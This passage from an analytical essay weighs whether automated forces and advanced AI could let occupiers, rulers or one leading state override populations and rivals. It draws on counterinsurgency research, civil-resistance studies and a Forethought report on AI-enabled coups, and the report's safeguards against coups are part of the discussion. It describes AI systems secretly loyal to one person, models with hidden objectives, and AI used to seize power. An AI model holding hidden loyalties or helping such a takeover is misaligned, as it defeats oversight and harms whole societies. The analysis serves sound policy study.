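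Robots that are better at destroying armies and seizing places should mainly help with aims that strong states already achieve at least three-quarters of the time. Strong states have more room to improve at aims that require compliance, but it's less clear how robots would help with those. The type of aim doesn't explain the whole gap in success rates, since governments may attempt the hardest political projects in the countries that are hardest to govern. But the gap is large enough to make a forecaster cautious about assuming that a stronger army will make a population more obedient.

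### Losing contact with the population

Occupation has always needed a lot of people. A common planning guideline, which grew out of 1995 work by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or half a million for a country of 25 million. Machines could reduce that number considerably. They can guard a bridge all night, patrol the same road every hour and search for bombs without putting soldiers at risk. They also don't desert, take bribes or kill civilians in revenge for a friend's death.

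*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) gives the main reason to doubt that automated force would defeat an insurgency. In its data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, governments won about four in five before the end of the First World War but only about two in five afterwards. Governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments fighting insurgents who had outside support.

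Lyall and Wilson, who measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle, argue that mechanised armies learn less about the local population. A nineteenth-century army moved on foot and had to find much of its food locally, so its soldiers dealt with villagers every day and learned who they were. A mechanised army brings its supplies with it, lives on large bases and mostly sees the country from its vehicles. This makes it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else, and to reward people who help the army or punish people who don't. The army's mistakes can then drive people towards the insurgents.

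They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was heavily mechanised, while the 101st Airborne had fewer vehicles and worked more on foot. The 101st gathered better information and faced less violence. The two divisions were in different parts of Iraq, so the difference may not be entirely due to vehicles. The 101st's success around Mosul didn't last. A much smaller force replaced it in early 2004, and insurgents overran much of the city that November.

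The pattern across 286 wars may have other causes. Armies mechanised in the same decades that nationalism spread, empires lost support at home, and insurgents gained better rifles and richer foreign backers. Lyall and Wilson controlled for some of these changes, but nationalism in particular is hard to measure.

Later research gives mixed support to Lyall and Wilson's idea that mechanised armies know less about whom they are fighting. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, although armies with less information might be expected to kill more civilians by mistake. Perhaps the mechanism is weaker than Lyall and Wilson thought, or mechanised armies make more mistakes but also win some fights sooner, and the effects cancel out. Units with armoured vehicles can also operate on foot, and Van Wie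 and Jacob Walden, who studied how American and British units rotated through Iraq, conclude that the number of vehicles should never be judged apart from how commanders use their troops.

A robot can't become a foot soldier in that way. In Lyall and Wilson's terms, an army of robots would be the most mechanised in history. It would need no local food, and each robot that replaced a soldier would leave one fewer person who might hear a rumour at a market.

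An automated force would also have sources of information that the armies in their data lacked. Drones can film every street, and software can trace a car back from a bombing to the house it came from. Intercepted phone calls reveal who knows whom. These sources could replace some of what soldiers learned by talking to people, especially about movements and meetings, but they are less useful for finding out what people intend. A camera may show a man digging beside a road at night, but a neighbour could say whether he is planting a bomb or clearing a drain, and who paid him.

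With translation software, a robot might eventually be able to ask villagers who the insurgents are. But people who inform on insurgents take a serious risk, and they usually want to know that somebody will protect them afterwards. Evidence from Chechnya suggests that local knowledge is valuable. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall, 2010) compared sweeps of villages by Russian troops with similar sweeps by Chechens fighting for Russia. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% more after the Chechen sweeps. The Chechen units were better at identifying insurgents and credibly threatening their families than Russian units with the same weapons.

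An occupier could use robots for the dangerous and boring work and local police for their local knowledge. This is probably more effective than using robots alone, but it makes the occupier dependent again on people who can desert, lie or change sides.

### What drone campaigns did to armed groups

The best evidence on the use of machines against armed groups comes from Pakistan, where the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, mostly between 2008 and 2014. Researchers disagree about the effect of these strikes, partly because they have asked different questions.

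*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) compared weeks with and without strikes in the same areas from 2007 to 2011. Militant attacks were fewer and less deadly in weeks with strikes. The comparison can't fully rule out that the United States struck at times when attacks were about to fall anyway.

In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) studied the whole programme of surveillance and strikes. The area it covered had previously had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They estimate that the programme reduced these by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month. They attribute much of the fall to fear. Militants who expected a strike at any moment avoided travelling, meeting and using phones, which made attacks harder to organise. If so, drones can weaken a group even when they aren't firing.

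Killing leaders seems to have worked less well. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2021) compared the aftermath of strikes that killed the targeted leader with that of strikes that missed. This is a better test than most, because whether a missile hits depends partly on luck. Groups whose leaders died carried out 43 more attacks over the next six months than groups whose leaders survived. Rigterink attributes this to new leaders struggling to control their fighters, some of whom had wanted to be more violent all along.

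These findings can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. Mir and Moore compare a place under constant surveillance with the same place before it, while Rigterink compares cases where a leader was killed with cases where the leader survived, with drones overhead in both. Surveillance could make a group less active overall even if the death of a particular leader made it more violent than it would otherwise have been. *Gone with the Wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) is harder to reconcile with these findings. It used changes in the wind, which affects whether drones can fly, to separate the effect of strikes from the reasons for ordering them, and found that strikes increased terrorism in Pakistan as a whole. Militants may have moved their attacks from the tribal areas to places the drones didn't cover.

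There is less evidence that strikes produced large numbers of local recruits. For *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) interviewed 167 people from North Waziristan, the district drones hit most, and found little sign that strikes had pushed people there to join the militants. People who feared the militants may have been more willing to talk to a researcher, so his sample may understate local anger at the strikes.

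Even on the favourable estimates, drones suppressed the groups but did not defeat them. The Pakistani army had to launch a ground offensive in 2014 to drive the Pakistani Taliban out of North Waziristan, and many of the fighters crossed into Afghanistan. The group's attacks in Pakistan rose sharply again after the Afghan Taliban, who had faced American drones for almost twenty years, took Kabul in 2021.

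### Constant surveillance and expulsion

The US drone campaign in Pakistan does not show how much an automated occupier could achieve. The United States had a few dozen large drones there, did not govern the territory, and set at least some limits on whom it killed. A ruthless government with hundreds of thousands of cheap machines might defeat an insurgency that earlier occupiers could not.

According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need a sanctuary the army can't reach and a population that feeds them, hides them and gives them information. Mao Zedong compared the fighters to fish and the people to the sea. Arreguín-Toft notes that an occupier can respond by making the fighters visible among the people, or by killing, expelling or imprisoning the people.

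Clearing forests and interning civilians have both worked against determined opponents. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and won after felling so much of Chechnya's forest that its guns could reach the mountain strongholds. Britain put Boer families in camps during the South African War, and the Boer guerrillas gave up in 1902. As many as 28,000 women and children died in the camps, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides.

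Machines could make this kind of campaign quicker and easier. Drones with thermal cameras can find people under trees without anyone clearing the forest. Covering a whole country is also now plausible. If one drone can watch 25 square kilometres and stay up for a third of the day, a country of 650,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Afghanistan, needs 78,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $780 million before maintenance and losses. An occupier would also need fewer people willing to carry out atrocities.

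Expulsion also changes the political problem. An occupier that drives out a hostile population no longer needs its compliance and can take the land by force alone. This replaces an aim that strong states usually fail to achieve with one they usually achieve. Azerbaijan's hold on Nagorno-Karabakh since the ethnic Armenians fled is a recent example.

Violence against civilians works less consistently when the people stay. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that weren't, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24% more in the shelled ones. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas 2011) found that American bombing pushed villages towards the Viet Cong. The Soviet war in Afghanistan killed perhaps a million people and drove more than five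 million abroad, but the insurgents used refugee camps and border areas in Pakistan as a base, and Soviet troops left in 1989.

If an occupier leaves the population in place, surveillance helps only if it can identify the insurgents, and even a small error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are innocent. Suppose a country has ten million adults, 20,000 of whom are insurgents, and software correctly flags 99% of the insurgents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 19,800 insurgents and 99,800 innocent people, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent. If the occupier killed them all, and one in every five innocent deaths led a relative or friend to join the insurgency, the insurgents would gain about as many fighters as they lost. Better software would help, but insurgents would also learn what triggers it.

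A ruthless occupier could avoid that problem by expelling everyone, but only if it wants the land more than the people. Mines, farmland and ports can be worth having without their former owners, particularly if robots can do the work, but a modern city is worth much less without the people who run it. Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that repressive conquerors have extracted a great deal of wealth from industrial societies, as Germany did from occupied Western Europe. So an occupier that needs workers may still profit if it frightens them enough, but it must keep watching them for as long as it stays.

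Closing the border may matter as much as watching the interior. Soviet forces in Afghanistan never cut the insurgents off from their bases in Pakistan, and Pakistan's own militants later survived by moving into Afghanistan. Drones and sensors could make a border much harder to cross, but fighters could still rest and train on the far side unless the occupier was prepared to attack the neighbouring country.

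Arreguín-Toft warns that barbarism can provoke foreign intervention and opposition at home even when it works militarily. Foreigners can also supply insurgents with drones, and some insurgents build their own. Rebels in Myanmar used modified commercial drones to bomb army outposts in an offensive that began in October 2023, and the army lost hundreds of positions over the following months. An occupier with 78,000 surveillance drones would have to protect their launch sites, charging stations and crews from people who know the country better and can buy some of the same parts.

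## Could a ruler with automated forces defeat the rest of a society?

Rulers who lose control of their own country usually can't withdraw, as a foreign occupier can when a war becomes too expensive. They also depend on soldiers and police who come from the population they are trying to control. Some writers think this dependence is the main limit on what rulers can do, and that machines could remove it. Even if these writers are right, a ruler who can kill anyone who disobeys may still need people's labor.

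### Arendt on power and violence

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, which other theorists usually treated as the same thing. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, so it depends on numbers and support, while violence depends on tools. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet revolutions still succeed, because those weapons are useful only while soldiers and police obey orders. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, arms changed hands within hours once obedience broke down.

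Arendt argued that no government had ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and supported one another. During the protests in France in May 1968, President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals and won their support with concessions. Arendt pointed out that he would never have had to leave Paris if he could have ordered them to help.

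She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She also quoted a forecast, still unfulfilled more than half a century later, that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

The exception is limited because Arendt thought violence could destroy power but never create it. She expected unarmed resistance to lose a direct clash with a ruthless enemy, and thought Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre under Stalin or Hitler. But she thought terror breaks up every group able to act together and eventually paralyses the country. She believed Soviet officials moved away from Stalinism mainly because they feared this paralysis. Robots might therefore let a ruler win every fight but leave him governing a society that barely functions.

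Roger Berkowitz applies Arendt's passage to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He accepts that people must still build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant is fully independent of other people. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves much more easily than soldiers can justify killing dissenters.

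Automation can also make loyalty much easier to buy, because the ruler depends on fewer people. Suppose a ruler replaces 500,000 soldiers with 50,000 machines and 5,000 technicians. Paying each technician $100,000 a year costs $500 million, while paying every soldier that much would cost $50 billion. But each technician has more leverage than a soldier, because one who changes sides might disable a whole fleet.

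### Guns, drones and democracy

In his 2014 essay *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the economics writer Noah Smith predicts that Arendt's exception will become real. He argues that warriors who had trained all their lives dominated the battlefield until guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one off his horse. Winning wars then came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win some of them over. Smith expects this dependence to end when robot armies become cheaper than infantry at any scale. Their owners, whom he calls "Robot Lords", could then ignore public opinion and refuse to pay taxes to support people who had lost their jobs to machines.

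Guns may have made democracy possible, but democracy took centuries to follow and clearly required other changes too. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay with a similar theme, objects that infantry and gunpowder had clearly overtaken cavalry by about 1500, and asks where the democracy was. Louis XIV later ruled France as an absolute monarch with an army of musketeers.

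Another reader thinks democracy arises when the best soldiers belong to a skilled class that is large enough to need a vote and organised enough to demand one. Athens depended on citizens who fought as heavy infantry and, a third reader adds, on the rowers of its warships. If this is right, the effect of automation depends on who operates the machines. A ruler who needs tens of thousands of skilled FPV drone pilots has to keep them willing to fight, while one whose machines all run on a single company's software mainly has to satisfy that company.

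Robots had not met Smith's condition by late 2026, because armies still needed infantry to take ground.

### Why elites make concessions

In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, elites accept democracy when they fear revolt and would lose more by repression than by giving way. Automated forces might change either condition.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 60 and everyone else gets 40. A revolt would succeed but destroy 45, leaving 55 for the people. They are better off revolting unless the elite offers them at least 15 more, which would leave the elite with 45. If repression instead costs the elite 20 in soldiers' pay and lost production, it keeps only 40, so it makes the concession.

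But a promise to pay 15 a year may not be enough, because the elite can stop paying once the crowds go home. Acemoglu and Robinson see democracy as a way to make the promise believable. Voting gives people control over taxes and spending even when they aren't threatening to revolt.

If machines cut the cost of repression from 20 to 5, the elite keeps 55 by using force and no longer has a reason to concede. Machines could also make revolts less likely to succeed. If a failed revolt leaves people with nothing, revolting is worth less than 40 on average once its chance of success falls below about 73%. The elite could then offer nothing and might not need to repress anyone. If robots also do most of the work, the elite loses less production when workers strike or soldiers shoot them.

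The model doesn't explain some historical cases, and it leaves out courts, parties and people's attachment to elections. It also treats the elite as a single actor. A president with a robot army could threaten business owners and judges as easily as the poor, so many powerful people would have reason to oppose such an army before it was ready.

### What happens when soldiers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. The dataset covers 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or liberate territory, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

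Unarmed crowds can't defeat an army that is willing to shoot them all, so when they win, it is usually because people the ruler depends on stop cooperating. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns are better at causing such defections, partly because armed campaigns give the government an excuse to fight back. Levine's summary of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns led to defections in the security forces. The book's web page mentions a 2026 erratum, so the exact share may have changed.

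The 60% figure doesn't show that defections caused the victories, since soldiers also abandon rulers who already seem likely to fall. The connection is clearer in individual cases, such as the Philippines in 1986, when the defence minister and a senior general turned against President Ferdinand Marcos. Crowds surrounded their bases to protect them, and marines ignored orders to attack. Marcos fled four days after the revolt began.

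Disobedience has this effect only if it spreads. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The government replaced him, and other units crushed the protests. Rulers also choose forces that are less likely to refuse. Facing mass protests in 2011, Bahrain's monarchy relied on police recruited abroad and on troops from Saudi Arabia. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes using enforcers from another ethnic group as an old strategy, and argues that autonomous weapons would make it possible on a much larger scale.

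Even an army that has obeyed for years may stop obeying. Bashar al-Assad survived Syria's 2011 uprising by using enormous violence, with help from Iran and Russia. In late 2024, his soldiers abandoned their positions and rebels reached Damascus in less than two weeks. Robots would not have deserted, but they might have stopped working once the mechanics who maintained them deserted.

People inside a regime can also resist by leaking its plans. When the Nazis planned to deport Denmark's Jews, a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, revealed when the round-up would begin. The Danes refused to help the Nazis, warned the Jews to hide and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. Bernstein recalls in *Violence* that Arendt admired the Danes for this. An automated force would include fewer people who could leak such plans.

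Soldiers' choices also decide coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. French generals seized Algiers in 1961, but their coup failed within days, largely because conscripts who heard de Gaulle on the radio refused to follow them.

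Governments have also become better at surviving protests even without robots, and automation would add to this trend. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

### The Forethought report

Davidson and colleagues wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They focus on AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. Such systems would outperform the best human experts in areas like weapons development and cyber operations, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

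They identify three conditions that would make coups more likely. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers might build systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. These conditions can reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a system's secret loyalty from outside inspectors.

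The main military path also depends on several assumptions:

| What would have to be true | Why Davidson and colleagues think it possible | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace soldiers completely | AI could greatly speed up military research | Robots still rarely take or hold ground without infantry |
| Armed forces deploy them widely | Governments fear falling behind a rival | Commanders may refuse to depend on machines they don't trust |
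| Enough machines follow one person | Command rules may be unclear, or someone may hide a loyalty or take control through a cyberattack | Separate suppliers and shared control make this harder |
| The remaining human forces stand aside | Small groups have carried out coups before | Soldiers have also refused, as in Algiers |

If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. In either case, someone would also have to attempt the coup. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the conclusion depends heavily on them.

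Davidson and colleagues describe another path, in which a leader or company secretly builds its own force without needing an automated national army. This assumes that AI can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human help, and that nobody notices in time. These conditions seem harder to meet, since even factories without workers need land, power and materials.

They propose that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces use several independent developers. To enforce these rules, developers would invite outside groups to test their systems, audit them for hidden aims, and maintain security that works even against their own executives. Companies would also share information and capabilities with legislators, auditors and others, so that no small group had a large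 private advantage.

Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, auditors who could inspect a model's training data found the hidden objective that researchers had given it, while a team that could only question the model did not. But military systems may be far better at hiding their aims, and governments may limit auditors' access for security reasons.

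The safeguards also conflict with the obedience armies usually want from a machine. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about the law, and the machine may not have reliable information about either's position. Commanders may also be reluctant to buy a weapon that can refuse their orders.

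A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could be harder to use in a coup than human soldiers, who sometimes follow a popular general. Automation could strengthen the existing check on rulers if people deliberately design it to. Democracies could do this through contracts, laws and oversight. A dictator buying a robot army would probably ask for personal loyalty instead, and the report's safeguards are mainly for democracies.

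A leader could also remove some of the safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this but argue that other powerful people would resist losing measures that protect them. They also think many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could defeat would prevent some coups.

### Would the ruler still need the population?

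The main disagreement over *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* is about what happens after a ruler wins the fighting. The essay suggests that states may become able to produce weapons without popular support, and that control of automated infrastructure may matter more than taxes on ordinary workers. A government could then ignore mass protests, although individual hackers and saboteurs might still cause serious damage.

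One commenter replies that the hard part of holding a country is winning legitimacy, and that a government without it can get very little out of a modern economy. Protesters can also turn ordinary rule into something like an occupation, which the commenter thinks governments lose between 5 and 20% of the time. The commenter gives no source for this estimate, but even a small risk could justify concessions. If a ruler would lose everything in a defeat, a 10% chance of losing justifies giving up as much as a tenth of what the ruler has to avoid the fight. If robots cut the risk to 1%, that limit falls to a hundredth.

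An opposing commenter thinks that legitimacy will matter less as people become less important to the economy, and that a ruler would need only enough robots to guard the mines and factories that produce more robots and goods. The first commenter answers that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. A third reader concludes that the two largely agree about how this would work and mainly disagree about whether rulers would go that far.

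A ruler's willingness to use mass violence probably depends on automation too. Like a foreign occupier, a ruler loses much less by killing or expelling people if machines can do their work, so automation could make mass violence more tempting even if rulers became no crueller.

Equatorial Guinea shows how much it matters whether a ruler's income depends on workers. President Francisco Macías Nguema killed or drove out perhaps a third of the population in the 1970s. Cocoa production, which needed workers, collapsed, and in 1979 his nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him with the help of soldiers. Since the 1990s Obiang's government has relied mainly on revenue from offshore oil, which needs very few local workers. Most of the population remained poor, and Obiang was still president more than 40 years after taking power.

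Other resource-rich governments still pay for public support. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including funding for 60,000 jobs in the ministry that runs the police. The monarchy did not need its citizens' labour to pump oil, but it needed them to stay calm and to staff its security forces. Smith cites Saudi Arabia as a warning of what could happen when repression becomes cheaper. The 2011 spending fits that concern, because robot police would have removed one reason for it.

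Myanmar shows that a government can survive for years without much cooperation from its population. After the army seized power in February 2021, large numbers of doctors, teachers and officials stopped work, and the economy shrank by about 18% that year. Most of the army stayed loyal, and the junta kept the largest cities. But by 2024 it had lost so many soldiers and positions that it introduced conscription. A shortage of willing soldiers limited the junta more directly than its lack of legitimacy did, and automated force is meant to make up for such a shortage.

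### What each side has to assume

People who think rulers will still need legitimacy must assume that a ruler's income will keep depending on many willing workers, or that sabotage will continue to take fewer resources than protecting against it. They must also assume that rulers won't remove the population. They would be wrong if a government lost the cooperation of most of its people but kept its mines, power stations and factories running for years, with machines doing most of the work and guarding the sites. Surviving a short crackdown would not be enough evidence, since many governments have done that with human soldiers.

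Those who think legitimacy will stop mattering have to assume much more about robots, which would need to guard a mine, run it, repair one another and make their own replacements. No country can do all of this alone today. Even Ukraine's drones rely on imported parts, and a ruler who depended on foreign chips would be vulnerable to foreign governments. Their view would look wrong if rulers with highly automated forces and industries kept making broad concessions, or fell when a few thousand technicians went on strike.

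A ruler could also lose to people at the top. A commenter on the essay argues that highly centralised governments suppress criticism, so leaders hear only flattery and make worse decisions. Such governments also have to delegate, which creates powerful subordinates, and they often handle succession badly. Macías was overthrown by a relative he had trusted with soldiers. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could replace even a ruler's closest allies and preserve the ruler's aims far into the future. This would solve the problem of disloyal deputies only if the machines remained loyal and the ruler could tell that they were.

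A ruler would also need people's help to reach that position. Soldiers would have to train the machines that would replace them, and engineers would have to build systems that could control their own neighbours. Many would refuse if the purpose were obvious. They would be more likely to agree if the machines seemed necessary against a foreign enemy. By the time the ruler used the same machines at home, there might be too few soldiers left for a refusal to matter.

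## Could a lead in AI let one state defeat all others?

A ruler whose machines control the population at home still has to deal with other states, which have their own armies and factories and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Some forecasters think a large enough lead in AI could let one state overcome all the others. They call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an actor has this advantage when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition.

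Some of these forecasts are economic and predict that the first country to automate its production will outbuild all others. Others are technological and predict that a country with much better AI would soon have weapons no rival could resist. Both kinds assume AI well beyond the systems of late 2026. Forecasters usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

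### A race between robot economies

Factories can make more machines but not more workers, which limits how fast industry can grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that AGI would remove this limit, because robots could build and run factories that make more robots. The robots would also be cheap. One that cost $30,000 and did $30 worth of labour every hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks.

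Binder used American government tables from 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, to calculate how fast an economy without human workers could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of it. Growth would be slower at first because few robots exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

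When economies grow this fast, small differences in speed soon matter. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of robots. One doubles its stock every six months and the other every 12. The contest success function turns the ratio between them into the faster country's chance of winning a war:

| Time | Robots, faster : slower | Ratio | Chance if m = 1 | Chance if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
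| Start | 1 : 1 | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 4 : 2 | 2:1 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 years | 16 : 4 | 4:1 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 years | 64 : 8 | 8:1 | 89% | 98% |

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year also gives a 4:1 lead in production. But that ratio stays the same once the second country starts growing at the same rate, so starting late is much less dangerous than growing slowly.

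Forethought considers a third possibility, in which economies grow faster as they get bigger:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose k is 1/600, and a leading country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40. After five years they produce 120 and 60, after nine years 600 and 100, and after 9.9 years 6,000 and about 118. The leader's share of total output rises from 60% to 98%, even though both sides follow the same rule. At ten years the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

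Most economists expect a few percentage points of growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series that sets out his method. He replies that economists usually avoid the question by assuming that AI won't be able to do most human work. That is a fair complaint, but his own calculation assumes the opposite. It shows how fast an automated economy could grow with existing production methods, and gives no evidence that AI will be able to run one. The average across 402 industries may also hide a bottleneck, since advanced chip production could be much harder to double every year than steel production.

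### Trade and copying

A country can't outgrow the rest of the world just by being the largest economy. According to Forethought, the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries could use the same technology and traded freely, they would form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster than the United States under the accelerating formula. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else under that formula.

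Forethought thinks a leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, and the United States would produce 73% of the total.

But Britain's history also shows the limits of an industrial lead. Britain used its lead to dominate India and defeat China in the Opium Wars, but it never gained similar control over the other large industrial powers. Germany and the United States copied its methods, and by 1913 each produced more steel than Britain.

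Forethought thinks the most serious objection to its argument is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. They can take a robot apart, steal software or train their models on the answers of the leader's models. The leader's companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, directing workers in German factories to build robots. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such deals, which would make its country poorer in the short run.

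In the robot race, the sooner the slower country copies the leader, the smaller the lead that remains. If after one year the slower country learns to double its stock every six months, the ratio stays at 2:1. If learning this takes three years, the ratio stays at 8:1. One objection is that spies and engineers work at human speed, so they would fall further behind a country whose research ran 100 times faster. This is a good objection for software but a weaker one for robots and factories, because the leader also needs time to build those, and the follower would have some AI of its own to help with the copying.

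Giving up trade would also be expensive. No country makes every part of an advanced chip by itself, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade could cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would take about 19 months to recover. The leading state might accept that loss for lasting dominance, or might threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

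Forethought concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. The bloc already produces more than half of world output. But a victory for the bloc would not be a victory for one state, and its weaker members might fear that the strongest would later outgrow them in the same way.

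One country may also lead in AI while another leads in industry. Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. China makes about 30% of the world's manufactured goods, roughly twice the American share, so it would have more factories to automate.

If a country did get far ahead, it might be able to make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Space offers far more energy than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. Forethought argues that a country producing 90% of world output could take a similar share of the solar system before others caught up. Claiming space resources would be more likely to preserve dominance than to create it, because rivals with 40% of world output could claim their own share.

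The economic forecast depends on a gap that keeps widening. Successful copying stops the gap from widening, so it could prevent the predicted outcome, while the cost of giving up trade would probably only delay it.

### From factories to armies

A country that is growing faster than its rivals may be militarily weak in the meantime, because it can't use the same output for both weapons and new factories. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year. One puts everything into growth and doubles its output every 12 months. The other puts half into weapons, so its output doubles every 20 months. After two years, the first produces 400 units a year but has built no weapons, while the second produces about 230 a year and has built about 156 units of weapons. Even if the first then switched entirely to weapons, it would need about seven more months to catch up.

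The leader also has to attack to conquer anyone. With a 4:1 lead, its chance of winning is 80% when m = 1 and 94% when m = 2. If a unit of effort is worth three times as much in defence, those chances fall to 57% and 64%. They would fall by the same amount if three equal rivals pooled their forces, because the ratio would become 4:3. If the three allies also had the defensive advantage, the leader's chance would be only 31% when m = 1 and 16% when m = 2.

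An alliance may prevent defeat or only postpone it, depending on the kind of lead. If the leader keeps growing twice as fast, its advantage over each rival reaches 16:1 after four years, and it has a 64% or 76% chance of winning even against all three allies with their defensive advantage. If the leader had only a head start, the ratio stays at 4:1 and the alliance can keep holding it off. But the allies have to stay together, and the leader can offer any one of them a separate deal.

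### A lead in technology

Forecasts based on technology don't require the leader to have the largest economy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that a state might gain from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue opponents without affecting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the state's mercy.

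They think a country could get there fastest by having AI do AI research without human help. One system might work 100 times faster than a person, and a developer might run 10,000 copies of it. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, a country that started six months before its rivals would make five years' worth of progress in that time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead might be decisive even against nuclear-armed states. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can produce a surprisingly one-sided battle, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its army made serious tactical mistakes.

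Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of the Aztec capital's defenders. The political scientist Jon Lindsay also mentions Cortés in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), but treats such lopsided contests as exceptions. Armies usually change how they fight when they see a new weapon coming.

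A state also has to turn its lead in research into a lead in equipment. AI might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but someone still has to test it, manufacture thousands of them and deploy them, and rivals can observe much of that work.

### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

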